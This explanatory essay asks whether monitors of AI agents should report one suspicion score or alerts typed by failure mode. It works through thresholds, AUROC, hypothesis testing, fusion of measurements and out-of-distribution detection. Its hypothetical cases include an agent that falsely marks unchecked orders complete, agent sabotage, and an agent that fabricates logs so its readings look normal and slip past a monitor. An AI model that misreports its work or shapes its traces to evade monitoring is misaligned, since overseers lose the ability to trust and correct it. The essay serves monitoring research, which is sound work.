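# One suspicion score or several: monitoring AI systems by type of failure

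## What a suspicion score is and what the argument against it claims

A monitor is a program or model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and reports possible failures. Many monitors report one number, a suspicion score, and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. The argument against a single score is that it hides how failures differ, which people need to know to respond well.

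Suppose an agent has to check six customer orders against delivery records. It reports all six complete, and the task's own completion score is 100%, but only three of the orders are right. A monitor reads the record of the run and gives it a suspicion score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least three explanations fit that score. The agent may have worked through all six orders and made honest mistakes, say two wrong quantities and one missing piece of evidence. It may have done three orders properly and marked the rest complete without checking them, which raises the completion score without the work being done. Or three delivery records may have arrived in a format unlike anything in the model's training data, and the agent misread them. Kezendirane's *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) is the source of the first two explanations and compares them at the same visible score and the same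 real progress. The 0.6 score and the unfamiliar format are hypothetical.

If the agent made honest mistakes, someone corrects the three entries and perhaps gives it a worked example. If it falsely reported work as complete, its other reports are also in doubt, and whoever runs the system has to close the loophole that let it do so. If the format was unfamiliar, it makes sense to send such records to a person for now and leave the rest of the agent's work alone. A reader who has only the 0.6 has no basis for choosing among these responses.

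### From evidence to alert

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that see only an agent's tool calls, only its written reasoning, or both. Each monitor turns this evidence into a score, and a higher score means a stronger case for sending the run to a human supervisor. Because the supervisor's time is limited, Ben-Levi and colleagues first choose what share of normal runs to flag, 5% in their main comparison. They score 620 harmless runs and set the threshold so that about 5% of them, or about 31 runs, score above it. A run then goes to a person when its score s is above the threshold q. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model is untrustworthy, commonly has a monitor rate suspicion on a numerical scale like this.

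According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, an alert means that an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. When the system stops a request, the documentation says developers should halt further actions in that conversation, keep the records, and have someone compare what the agent did with the work the developers intended. Some alerts also have a category field, which can be empty.

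Nine invented runs show how to grade a monitor. The agent in question normally needs about 20 steps.

| Run | What happened | Steps taken | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 18 | 0.05 |
| B | Normal | 19 | 0.10 |
| C | Normal | 20 | 0.20 |
| D | Normal | 21 | 0.40 |
| E | Normal | 22 | 0.70 |
| F | Gave up early | 4 | 0.25 |
| G | Gave up early | 6 | 0.60 |
| H | Stuck in a loop | 48 | 0.80 |
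| I | Stuck in a loop | 60 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags E, G, H and I. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal runs that it flags, which is one in five, or 20%. Its miss rate is the share of failures that it doesn't flag, which is one in four (run F), or 25%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used these two rates to compare 22 language models as monitors, and found that models with a low miss rate tended to have a high false alarm rate. Moving the threshold produces the same trade-off in the table. At 0.22, the monitor catches all four failures but flags two of the five normal runs. At 0.75, it raises no false alarms but misses half the failures.

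A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen normal case. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one failure and one normal run. Run F outscores three of the normal runs, G outscores four, and H and I outscore all five. The failure therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect monitor reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the score ranks failures below normal cases.

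### Failure modes and their signatures

Giving up and looping are two failure modes. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", with examples such as a valve that does not open and a software timeout that runs out too early. For AI systems, it is useful to assign two failures to different modes if they have different causes or if people should respond to them differently. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses nine modes of agent failure, including misreading the goal, picking the wrong tool, looping, and trusting malicious content from outside. Giving up early is easy to overlook. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes agents that stop before the task is done, raise no error and answer fluently.

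A failure mode's signature is the pattern of measurements it tends to produce. Control engineers have long used signatures to identify faults. In the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), each fault has a list of zeros and ones that records which warning signals it sets off, and engineers look for the list that matches the signals they observe. This works only if the lists differ. *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) gives a small example in which two faults produce the same two symptoms, so an engineer can tell that something is wrong but not which fault it is.

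Two failure modes have opposite signatures when they move the same measurement in opposite directions from its normal value. In the table, giving up lowers the step count to 4 or 6, and looping raises it to 48 or 60. A list of zeros and ones would mark the step count as abnormal in both cases but lose the direction. A monitor could use the step count as its suspicion score, since Naagarajan and Streif found that failing runs were longer in the data they studied. In the table, though, the two loops score higher than every normal run and the two early exits score lower than every normal run. The failing run therefore scores higher in 10 of the 20 pairings of a failing run with a normal one. That gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though all four failures are far outside the normal range.

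A failure's severity, meaning how bad it is, is separate from its mode. Mazaheri and Mazaheri label the kind of mistake and its consequence independently, because the same mistake can have different effects. For example, a wrong file name wastes a second in a search but may destroy a month's work in a delete command. Sheahan (2026) made a similar distinction at OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, where AI judges explained what had gone wrong in a conversation and also graded its severity from 0 to 7.

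Confidence, the monitor's estimate of how likely it is that anything went wrong at all, is different again. A score of 0.6 on its own could mean a 60% chance of some failure, or near certainty that a moderate failure occurred. Kezendirane's instructions to the monitor define the number as "a rating, not a probability", which rules out the first reading but doesn't specify another.

A root cause is the defect that started the trouble in a particular run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical chain in which a tool returns an error, the agent reasons badly while trying to recover, and the run ends in an infinite loop. A monitor that reports "loop" correctly identifies the failure mode, but an engineer still has to find the broken tool.

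### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on one suspicion score runs as follows.

1. Failures of AI systems differ in kind as well as in degree.
2. Some kinds of failure have opposite signatures.
3. One number cannot carry the difference between kinds.
4. The right response depends on the kind.
5. The gain from knowing the kind exceeds the cost of more detailed alerts.

If all five hold, monitors should issue typed alerts, which name the suspected failure mode as well as reporting that something is wrong.

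Without premise 2, the complaint is only about diagnosis. The monitor finds the failures, but people then lack the information to deal with them. Premise 2 adds a complaint about detection. When failures have opposite signatures, a score that treats only one direction as suspicious will miss some of them entirely, as the step count missed the early exits.

Premise 3 concerns fusion, the combining of several measurements into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. A precedent from safety engineering is the risk priority number used by hospital physicists who plan radiation therapy. They list the ways a treatment could go wrong, mark each from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three marks. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues,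 2026) ranked 63 possible failures this way. An overly complex treatment plan and a plan that someone had altered after treatment began both scored 96, but only the altered plan had a severity mark of 8 or more. In 2019, car industry bodies introduced a look-up table that gives severity the most weight, but it still combines the three marks into one rating of high, medium or low priority. The precedent shows that a carelessly built number can hide something important, but premise 3 makes a stronger claim.

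Evidence from AI agents is more direct. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tests signals drawn from log-probabilities, the numerical likelihoods that a language model assigns to pieces of text. A second model's one-word verdict worked best for judging whether a whole task had come out right. The likelihood of the agent's exact text worked better when the error could be in the details the agent passed to a tool. Combining the signals did not reliably preserve the strengths of each. In one group of tests, adding a third signal to a combination of two lowered the AUROC from 0.655 to 0.625. So the best evidence of failure can depend on the kind of failure, at least for signals of this type.

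For premise 4, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* matches remedies to failure types. It recommends retries for tool errors, better prompts for reasoning errors, a link to reliable sources for fabricated facts, and hard limits in the software for infinite loops. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in a program that runs alongside an agent. If the agent produces an action in an invalid format, the program prompts it for a corrected one. If the agent has stalled or is reasoning without evidence, the program supplies advice from earlier recoveries of the same type.

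Ji and colleagues also give an example of a remedy applied in the wrong place. In a simulated online shop, an older monitor treated an unchanged page as a sign that the agent had stalled. In one task the agent had stalled, and the warning helped. In another, the agent had just selected valid product options, and the warning made it leave the page and lose them. When Ji and colleagues intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the average reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent earned with no help. The full system reached 0.468. These figures support premise 4 only in part. They show that a misplaced response does harm, but the full system also checks whether to intervene and learns from past repairs, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from knowing the type of failure.

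### The case for one number

Defenders of the single score can argue that an alert only has to help a supervisor decide whether to open a run. For that decision, a monitor needs only to rank runs correctly by urgency, which a single number can do. Yang and colleagues also treat monitoring as a yes-or-no problem. Their test cases cover safety violations, bias and the gaming of evaluations, but the monitor only has to detect whether misbehaviour is present.

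On this view, opposite signatures are an argument only against badly designed scores. Replacing the step count in the table with its distance from 20 gives the early exits scores of 16 and 14 and the loops scores of 28 and 40, while no normal run scores above 2. This raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 1 with a single score. Premise 2 can therefore be true without giving a reason for typed alerts, provided the designers know what a normal run looks like. The new score is high for both early exits and loops, but a supervisor who opens the run will quickly see whether it has 4 steps or 60.

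Rangel and colleagues' results also give this view some support. The look-up table selected seven failures as high-risk. All seven were among the 30 that the older method selected, and they included the two with the highest risk priority numbers. But Rangel and colleagues point out that this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods start from the same marks.

Identifying the type of a failure is also harder than detecting that one occurred, and harder to test. Naagarajan and Streif examined monitors meant to identify the step at which a run went irreversibly wrong. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step. They studied where failures occur, not their type, but a monitor that always picked the most common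 type would look accurate for the same reason. Using separate detectors also increases false alarms. Five independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together flag about 23% of normal runs (1 − 0.95⁵), unless their designers raised the thresholds and accepted more misses.

Much of the disagreement depends on who identifies the type of failure, and when. If a person has time to read each flagged run, a label from the monitor saves a few minutes at most, and a wrong label may waste more time than that. Automatic systems respond without waiting for a person. OpenAI's system can stop a conversation by itself, which doesn't require knowing the type of failure. Sentry has to choose between repairs in the middle of a run, before anyone can read the transcript, so its detector must identify the type of failure as well as flag it.

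## When one number loses information and when it does not

A numerical example helps separate the complaint about detection from the complaint about diagnosis. Suppose a monitor takes one measurement of each run, such as the step count, and rescales it so that ordinary runs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The readings follow a normal distribution. Failure A, perhaps a loop, shifts the mean to +3, and failure B, perhaps giving up early, shifts it to −3.

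| Rule for raising an alert | Ordinary runs flagged | A caught | B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading above 1.645 | 5% | 91% | almost none |
| Reading below −1.645 | 5% | almost none | 91% |
| Distance from 0 above 1.96 | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Distance from 0 above 1.645 | 10% | 91% | 91% |

A designer thinking only of loops would choose the first rule, which catches about two in a million cases of B. The AUROC of the raw reading is 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B, so a run with failure B nearly always looks safer than an ordinary run. The third rule uses the absolute value of the reading, and its AUROC is about 0.97 for both failures. Like the distance from 20 steps earlier, this single number can detect both failures even though they move the reading in opposite directions.

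Any yes-or-no rule, however many measurements it uses, is equivalent to a single number that equals 1 when the rule flags a run and 0 when it does not. For example, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a threshold on the distance from an interval's midpoint can replace a rule that accepts all readings inside the interval. Detection alone therefore never needs more than one number, as long as the designers know which number to compute.

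The absolute value hides which failure occurred. Readings of +3 and −3 both become 3, and A and B produce the same distribution of scores, so someone who thought A and B equally likely before seeing the score should still think so afterwards. The sign of the raw reading would almost always have shown which one occurred, because fewer than one in a million of the A cases that the third rule flags have a negative reading.

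The raw reading is also one number, so premise 3 is false as worded. A single number can distinguish the two kinds of failure if people treat values above 1.96 as A and values below −1.96 as B. It cannot also rank runs purely by the strength of the evidence that something went wrong, because equally strong cases of A and B would then need the same score. A designer could encode both kind and strength by adding 100 to the absolute value whenever the sign is positive, but people would then have to decode 103 as "failure A, strength 3", which makes the score a typed alert.

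### The best score against a known failure

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson asked which readings a test should flag to catch the most failures if it may flag only a fixed share of ordinary cases. Their answer for a single type of failure, when the distribution of its readings is fully known, is now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is a reading's probability density under the failure divided by its density in ordinary cases. The best test flags the readings with the highest ratios, with the cutoff set so that it flags the allowed share of ordinary cases.

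The proof starts from the effects of flagging a reading, which adds false alarms in proportion to how common the reading is in ordinary cases and detections in proportion to how common it is under the failure. Any other rule with the same false alarm rate must leave out some readings whose likelihood ratio is above the cutoff and include some below it. This exchange keeps the false alarm rate the same but reduces detections. The proof holds for any number of measurements per reading, so a hundred measurements can be combined into one likelihood ratio, and no other use of them will detect that particular failure more often at the same false alarm rate.

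For failure A the ratio is exp(3x − 4.5), where x is the reading. It rises with x, so the best test flags high readings, and no test with 5% false alarms can catch more than 91% of A. For failure B the ratio is exp(−3x − 4.5), which falls as x rises, so the best test flags low readings. The two tests have all their false alarms at opposite ends of the scale, so no test here is uniformly most powerful, which is the statistical term for being the best test against every alternative.

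Neyman and Pearson considered this case, in which the mean of a normal population may lie on either side of the expected value. They did not think it would cause difficulty in practice, because an investigator can see which side the sample falls on and apply the threshold for that side. With a 5% threshold on each side, this is the last rule in the table, which catches 91% of each type of failure but flags 10% of ordinary runs. If false alarms must stay at 5%, covering both directions lowers detection of each type from 91% to 85%.

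No other test that treats the two directions alike can avoid that loss either. Paindaveine (2023), in *On UMPS hypothesis testing*, considers tests that are equally sensitive to shifts of the same size in either direction. For normally distributed readings, the absolute-value test is the best of these against every shift. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University derive the same test from a weaker requirement, that a test should never flag failures less often than ordinary cases. The first rule in the table falls far short of this requirement, since it flags 5% of ordinary runs but almost no cases of B.

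The shape of the bell curve also matters. Paindaveine examines the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar peak but much fatter tails, so ordinary cases sometimes give extreme readings. With this distribution and a 5% false alarm rate, the absolute value is not the best symmetric test against shifts smaller than about 22 units. Against any one of those shifts, a better test flags a band of intermediate distances and ignores the most extreme readings, because those come from ordinary cases nearly as often as from failures. Something similar could happen with step counts if a few honest tasks take an extremely large number of steps.

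Knowing how often each failure occurs changes the best score again. If A and B occur in known proportions, their mixture is a single specified alternative, and the lemma applies to it. When they are equally common, the best score is the absolute value. When A accounts for 90% of failures, the best rule with 5% false alarms flags readings above about 1.72 or below about −2.45. It catches 90% of A and 71% of B, or 88% of all failures, compared with 85% for the absolute value. But if the proportions later reverse, the same rule catches only 73% of failures. The score depends on the proportions the designer assumed, and a reader who sees only the score cannot remove that assumption.

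The absolute value requires little knowledge of failures because it flags whatever is rare among ordinary runs, but it misses failures that keep readings close to the centre. In a hypothetical failure C, an agent fabricates its log and the readings come out suspiciously average, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The third rule catches essentially none of these runs, and the AUROC of the absolute value is about 0.06. A and B raise the new score while C lowers it, just as A and B moved the old score in opposite directions. One number could again cover all three, but only if somebody had thought of C.

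Zhang and colleagues point out that where ordinary and abnormal inputs overlap, a monitor with a wrong model of ordinary inputs can outperform one with a perfect model, if the errors happen to make its score match the likelihood ratio. In the example, a monitor built with perfect knowledge of ordinary runs uses the absolute value as its score and catches 85% of A. Adding knowledge of A raises that to 91%.

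### Measuring one thing and fusing several

Fusing several measurements into one score can also lose information, because the measurements can cancel. Suppose a looping agent takes more steps than usual but writes less at each step. Its step reading averages +3 and its writing reading averages −3, while in ordinary runs both average 0 and vary independently. The +3 and −3 average to 0. If the random variation is the same in both kinds of run, the mean of the two readings has exactly the same distribution in failing runs as in ordinary ones. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, and a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary runs also flags 5% of the failures.

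Taking the absolute value of the average does not help, because the readings have already cancelled. Squaring each reading before adding the squares catches about 97% of these failures with 5% false alarms. Subtracting the second reading from the first catches more than 99%, because for this failure the difference ranks runs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. But the difference is useless against a failure that raises both readings to +3, where the average works best. The sum of squares catches 97% of that failure too. Averaging over time carries the same risk, because an agent that rushes through the first half of a task and stalls in the second can have an ordinary average pace.

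Geneticists face this problem when they study rare variants, uncommon changes in DNA. Single rare variants are hard to link to a disease, so researchers test all the variants in a gene together. Burden tests add up the variants before looking for a link. *Rare variant analysis of blood pressure phenotypes* explains that these tests assume all the variants affect risk in the same direction, and that they lose power if some raise the risk while others lower it. A later method, the sequence kernel association test (SKAT), computes a score for each variant first, then takes a weighted sum of the squared scores. According to *Genetics in parkinson's disease*, this order of steps is why SKAT can handle variants with opposite effects.

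Simulations with *RAREsim2*, a program that generates artificial genetic data, confirm the pattern. The burden test was more powerful when effects were in the same direction, and SKAT was substantially more powerful when they were in opposite directions. SKAT-O, which combines the two, kept high power in both situations. Each of these methods summarises a gene in one number, so choosing a better number restored the power that the burden test lost when effects were in opposite directions.

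A researcher who finds a link with SKAT after the burden test has failed cannot conclude that the gene contains effects in opposite directions. SKAT can also outperform the burden test when no variant is protective, because variants with no effect dilute the burden test's sum. To find out whether the effects are in opposite directions, the researcher has to examine them before they are combined into one number. *Rare variant analysis of blood pressure phenotypes* mentions one method that does so with two separate statistics, one for an excess of risk variants and one for an excess of protective variants.

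### When expected loss is enough

The best case for a single number comes from decision theory. People read alerts to act on them, so a monitor could report how much is at stake instead of how likely a failure is. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the standard method, which assigns a loss to every combination of true state and decision, weights the losses by the probability of each state, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. The decisions need not match the states one for one. For example, a monitor might distinguish several kinds of failure while its user has only two options.

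Consider two sessions of an AI agent, each with a 0.30 chance of failure. In the first, that chance consists of 0.05 for sabotage and 0.25 for an honest error. In the second, it consists of 0.001 for sabotage and 0.299 for an error. Let sabotage cost 1,000 and an error cost 10. The expected losses are:

- first session: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 10 = 52.5
- second session: 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.299 × 10 ≈ 4.0

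If a review costs 20 and prevents the whole loss, only the first session is worth reviewing. A monitor that reported the chance of failure would score both sessions 0.30, so the score could not be used to tell them apart. A monitor that reported expected loss would lead to the right decision for both, without identifying the type of failure.

With two actions and agreed costs, this defence holds exactly. The expected cost of leaving a run alone minus the expected cost of reviewing it gives a single number, and the run should be reviewed if that number is positive. Nothing else about the run, including a label, could change the decision. The monitor still has to estimate the chances of sabotage and error separately to compute 52.5, so it must distinguish them internally even if the alert doesn't show them.

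One score can still be enough when there are three possible actions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses Chow's rule, a 1970 rule for classifiers that can answer yes, answer no or decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no when it is below 0.2, and decline in between. One probability with two thresholds is enough to choose among the three actions because declining lies between the other two. A monitor could work the same way if its responses increased in severity, from logging a run to reviewing it to stopping the agent, and a single quantity determined how severe the response should be.

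A single number loses needed information when different actions fix different failures. Suppose an automatic correction adds a loss of 1 and removes the loss from errors, but does nothing about sabotage. Suspending the agent's access adds a loss of 2 and removes the loss from sabotage, but does not fix the errors. The table compares the second session with a third that has the same expected loss.

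| | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sabotage | 0.001 | 0.0039 |
| Chance of an honest error | 0.299 | 0.009 |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Expected cost of correcting | 2.00 | 4.90 |
| Expected cost of suspending | 4.99 | 2.09 |

Correction is the best response to the second session but is worse than doing nothing in the third. A reader who sees 3.99 for both cannot tell that they need different responses. The monitor could instead report a code for the recommended action, such as 1 for correcting and 2 for suspending, but that would be a typed alert in numeric form.

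*Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) studies how many numbers a learning system must output to support the best decision under a given table of costs. With n possible states, n − 1 numbers are enough for every table, because the n probabilities add up to 1. The example has three states (no failure, error and sabotage), so it needs at most two numbers. Some tables need far fewer. One of the paper's examples is the Hamming loss, which counts how many of several yes-or-no answers are wrong. Ten kinds of failure that can occur together give 1,024 possible combinations, but under this loss ten probabilities are enough, one for each kind.

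Uncertainty about frequencies weakens the defence of a single score even when there are only two actions. The 0.05 chance of sabotage in the first session depends partly on how common sabotage is, which may be unknown. If it is a tenth as common as the monitor's designers assumed, the expected loss falls from 52.5 to about 7.9, and the review is no longer worth 20. Redoing this calculation requires the separate probabilities, because nobody can tell from the 52.5 alone how much of it came from sabotage.

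The same problem arises when people disagree about how bad a failure would be. In the first session, a review is worthwhile only if the loss from sabotage exceeds 350. A security team might put that loss at 1,000 and a product team at 100. Given the two probabilities, each team could make a sensible decision using its own figure, but the expected loss already includes one team's figure. Neyman and Pearson left such judgements to the investigator. They compared them to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger of letting a guilty person go.

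*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) studies what a predictor must report so that people who weigh errors differently can all make good decisions. The paper calls these reported quantities sufficient statistics for a family of loss functions. It covers outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, which could represent the severity of a failure, and a broad family of losses that are convex and do not change too abruptly. A number of statistics proportional to about 1/ε^(2/3) is enough to bring the error down to ε for the whole family, so making the error a thousand times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many statistics. Even a monitor that measures only severity may need to report several numbers if the people reading its alerts weigh severity differently.

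### How far the impossibility result reaches

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) appear to prove premise 3. They argue that any single score must confuse some kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is input unlike the data a model was trained on. Their proposition extends a result by Zhang and colleagues about a test that uses a score to judge one input at a time.

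The earlier result applies to any score computed from an input, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the distribution P of ordinary inputs. It assumes that, for some range of scores that ordinary inputs produce, knowing the score does not determine the input. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is then a different distribution Q whose scores are distributed exactly as under P. A test that thresholds this score flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P at every threshold, which is no better than guessing. Jaziri and colleagues show that there are at least two such distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, which differ from each other, and that the score cannot separate any of the three.

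The absolute value illustrates the proof. The proof groups inputs that have the same score, so +2 and −2 form one group and +0.5 and −0.5 another. It then splits each group into two parts, here the positive and the negative reading. Q₁ makes the first part of each group less likely and scales the group back up to its original total probability. Q₂ does the same with the second part. In ordinary runs, half the readings are positive. If the construction halves the weight of the part it disfavours, a third are positive under Q₁ and two thirds under Q₂. But every group keeps its total probability, so the absolute value exceeds 1.96 in 5% of cases under P, Q₁ and Q₂ alike, and no number of scores would reveal the change.

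The proof of this limit requires only groups of inputs that share a value and can be split, so it does not depend on the number of dimensions. If we replace the score with a list of fifty measurements, inputs that agree on all fifty form a group, and the same construction produces new versions of Q₁ and Q₂. The proposition therefore applies to any summary that discards information, including lists of numbers. Jaziri and colleagues instead attribute the limit to the collapse of many dimensions into one, and Zhang and colleagues also explain their result by comparing a score to a one-dimensional projection.

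The same limit can apply to DISC, the alternative that Jaziri and colleagues propose. DISC adds noise to an input, has a diffusion model (a model trained to remove noise) reconstruct it, and compares the reconstruction with the original using several measures at several noise levels. This produces a long vector instead of a single score, but the vector is still a summary of the input. If different images can share a vector, DISC will also be unable to distinguish some distributions of images. The case for DISC therefore has to rest on their image experiments, which are separate evidence that the vector helps to tell kinds apart.

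The proposition does not apply to a single number that discards nothing. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which anyone can recover both numbers. A similar code can represent a whole list of measurements as one number that no other list shares, so there are no groups to split. The loss therefore comes from discarding information, not from using one number. Such a code would still be useless as a suspicion score, because a higher value would not mean a more suspicious run.

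The proposition also doesn't quite match the practical complaint about suspicion scores. Q₁ and Q₂ escape detection altogether, whereas the absolute value detects A and B well but confuses them with each other. The same construction can cover that case if it starts from failure A instead of from ordinary runs. Within each pair of opposite readings, A makes the positive one far more likely, and shifting the probability to the negative one turns A into B without changing the distribution of scores. So when a summary discards information, a different distribution of readings can produce the same scores as a failure, but the proof does not show that anyone will ever meet a failure with that distribution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must specify which abnormal inputs matter before they can compare detectors.

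Adding a measurement to a summary can only split its groups further, so any distributions the summary already distinguished remain distinguishable. Whether the addition also separates distributions that the summary could not distinguish depends on the measurement. For example, adding the square of the reading to its absolute value does not help a monitor distinguish A from B, but adding the sign does.

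## Telling kinds of unfamiliar input apart

Researchers, working mostly with images, divide out-of-distribution inputs into two kinds. In covariate shift, familiar things look different, as when photographs of dogs give way to cartoons of dogs, or handwritten digits to typed ones. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In semantic shift, new kinds of thing appear, as when a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane, a label that had probability zero in its training data. *OODBench* (2026) applies the same definitions to models that handle both images and text. In the opening example, an ordinary delivery recorded in a new file layout is covariate shift, while a customs seizure is semantic shift if the agent has only seen deliveries.

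Under covariate shift, the correct label is still among those the model can choose. The operator can clean the input, convert it to the usual format, or train the model to cope with the variation. Under semantic shift, every label the model can choose is wrong, so the operator has to reject the input and, if similar inputs will follow, retrain the model with a new class.

A remedy for one kind of unfamiliar input can worsen performance on the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained one image classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of foreign images. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered the classifier's accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. This is better evidence for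 premise 4 than the online shop example, because the harm came from a remedy suited to only one of the two kinds of failure.

Knowing which of the two kinds an input belongs to does not always determine the right response, though. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shift as a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task impossible. A photograph too dark to show anything should be rejected, even if it is a photograph of a dog. Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Full-spectrum benchmarks, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses, count shifted images of familiar things as normal. Under a rival definition, failure detection, a detector should flag any input the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason.

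### When foreign inputs look too normal

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can assign a likelihood to any new input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flagging inputs with low likelihood can fail badly as a way to detect foreign ones. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers needed an average of 2.39 bits per pixel value and the CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

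Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the house numbers, it did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. A designer who has only normal data may therefore not know whether to treat high or low likelihoods as suspicious.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered a geometric explanation. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 independent directions, nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. A model with this distribution would almost never produce a point at the centre, even though the likelihood is highest there. They conjectured that the house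 numbers likewise have high likelihood but are unlike what the model would typically produce.

Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test therefore checks for likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low. It averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs, subtracts the average for the training data, and flags the batch if the absolute difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from normal images kept out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms.

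The test requires batches, which is a drawback for a monitor that has to evaluate one input at a time. It also averages before taking the absolute value, so a batch that mixes inputs with unusually high and unusually low likelihoods could pass as normal.

A two-sided test also fails when unfamiliar inputs have ordinary likelihoods. One model trained on pictures of clothing assigned almost the same range of likelihoods to images of letters, and the typicality test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. This is close to the case in the proof, where different distributions produce identical scores. A second test, which used both the images and the model, flagged every batch of letters but only 59% of the batches of handwritten digits, while the typicality test flagged every batch of digits.

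An appendix to Jaziri and colleagues' paper contains an even clearer case of opposite signatures. The normal data are photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object. The suspicion score is the energy score, which is high when a classifier responds only weakly to an image. Handwritten digits had a higher energy score than ImageNet photographs 83% of the time, but CIFAR-10 photographs did so only 15% of the time. The score therefore separates both sets from ImageNet fairly well, but in opposite directions. Its average AUROC over eight foreign sets is about 0.5, the same as a useless score would get. Premise 2 therefore holds for at least some image classifiers, and reporting only an average AUROC can hide this.

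### New objects and familiar objects in new styles

Photographs of new objects often also come from a new source, so many test sets mix the two kinds of shift. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set to separate them. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that the 1,000 ImageNet classes came from, so that the style of the photographs would match. They also removed classes that overlap with the familiar ones. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, which is a familiar class.

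Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 neural networks. At separating photographs of new objects from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.81. The simplest, which uses only the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label, reached 0.80. The researchers then replaced the ordinary photographs with sketches of familiar objects. The simplest detector's AUROC fell to 0.46, and a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images scored 0.26. All nine scored below 0.5, meaning they usually rated a sketch of a familiar object as more foreign than a photograph of a new one.

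An operator who treated every alert as a new class would discard a great deal of usable input. With the threshold set to reject 75% of the new objects, the simplest detector also rejected 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and 54% of the correctly labelled photographs with blur, noise or other corruption. ViM, a more recent detector, rejected 22% and 85% respectively.

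An AUROC of 0.26 shows that the score carries some information about the kind of shift, since reversing it would give 0.74. But reversing it helps only if the operator knows that sketches are the alternative. When corrupted photographs replaced sketches, several detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.56, so their scores were of little use, reversed or not.

Different covariate shifts can also move a detector's score in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The detectors still rated blurry images as foreign and noisy ones as more normal than clean photographs. This suggests that part of the score reflects simple image statistics.

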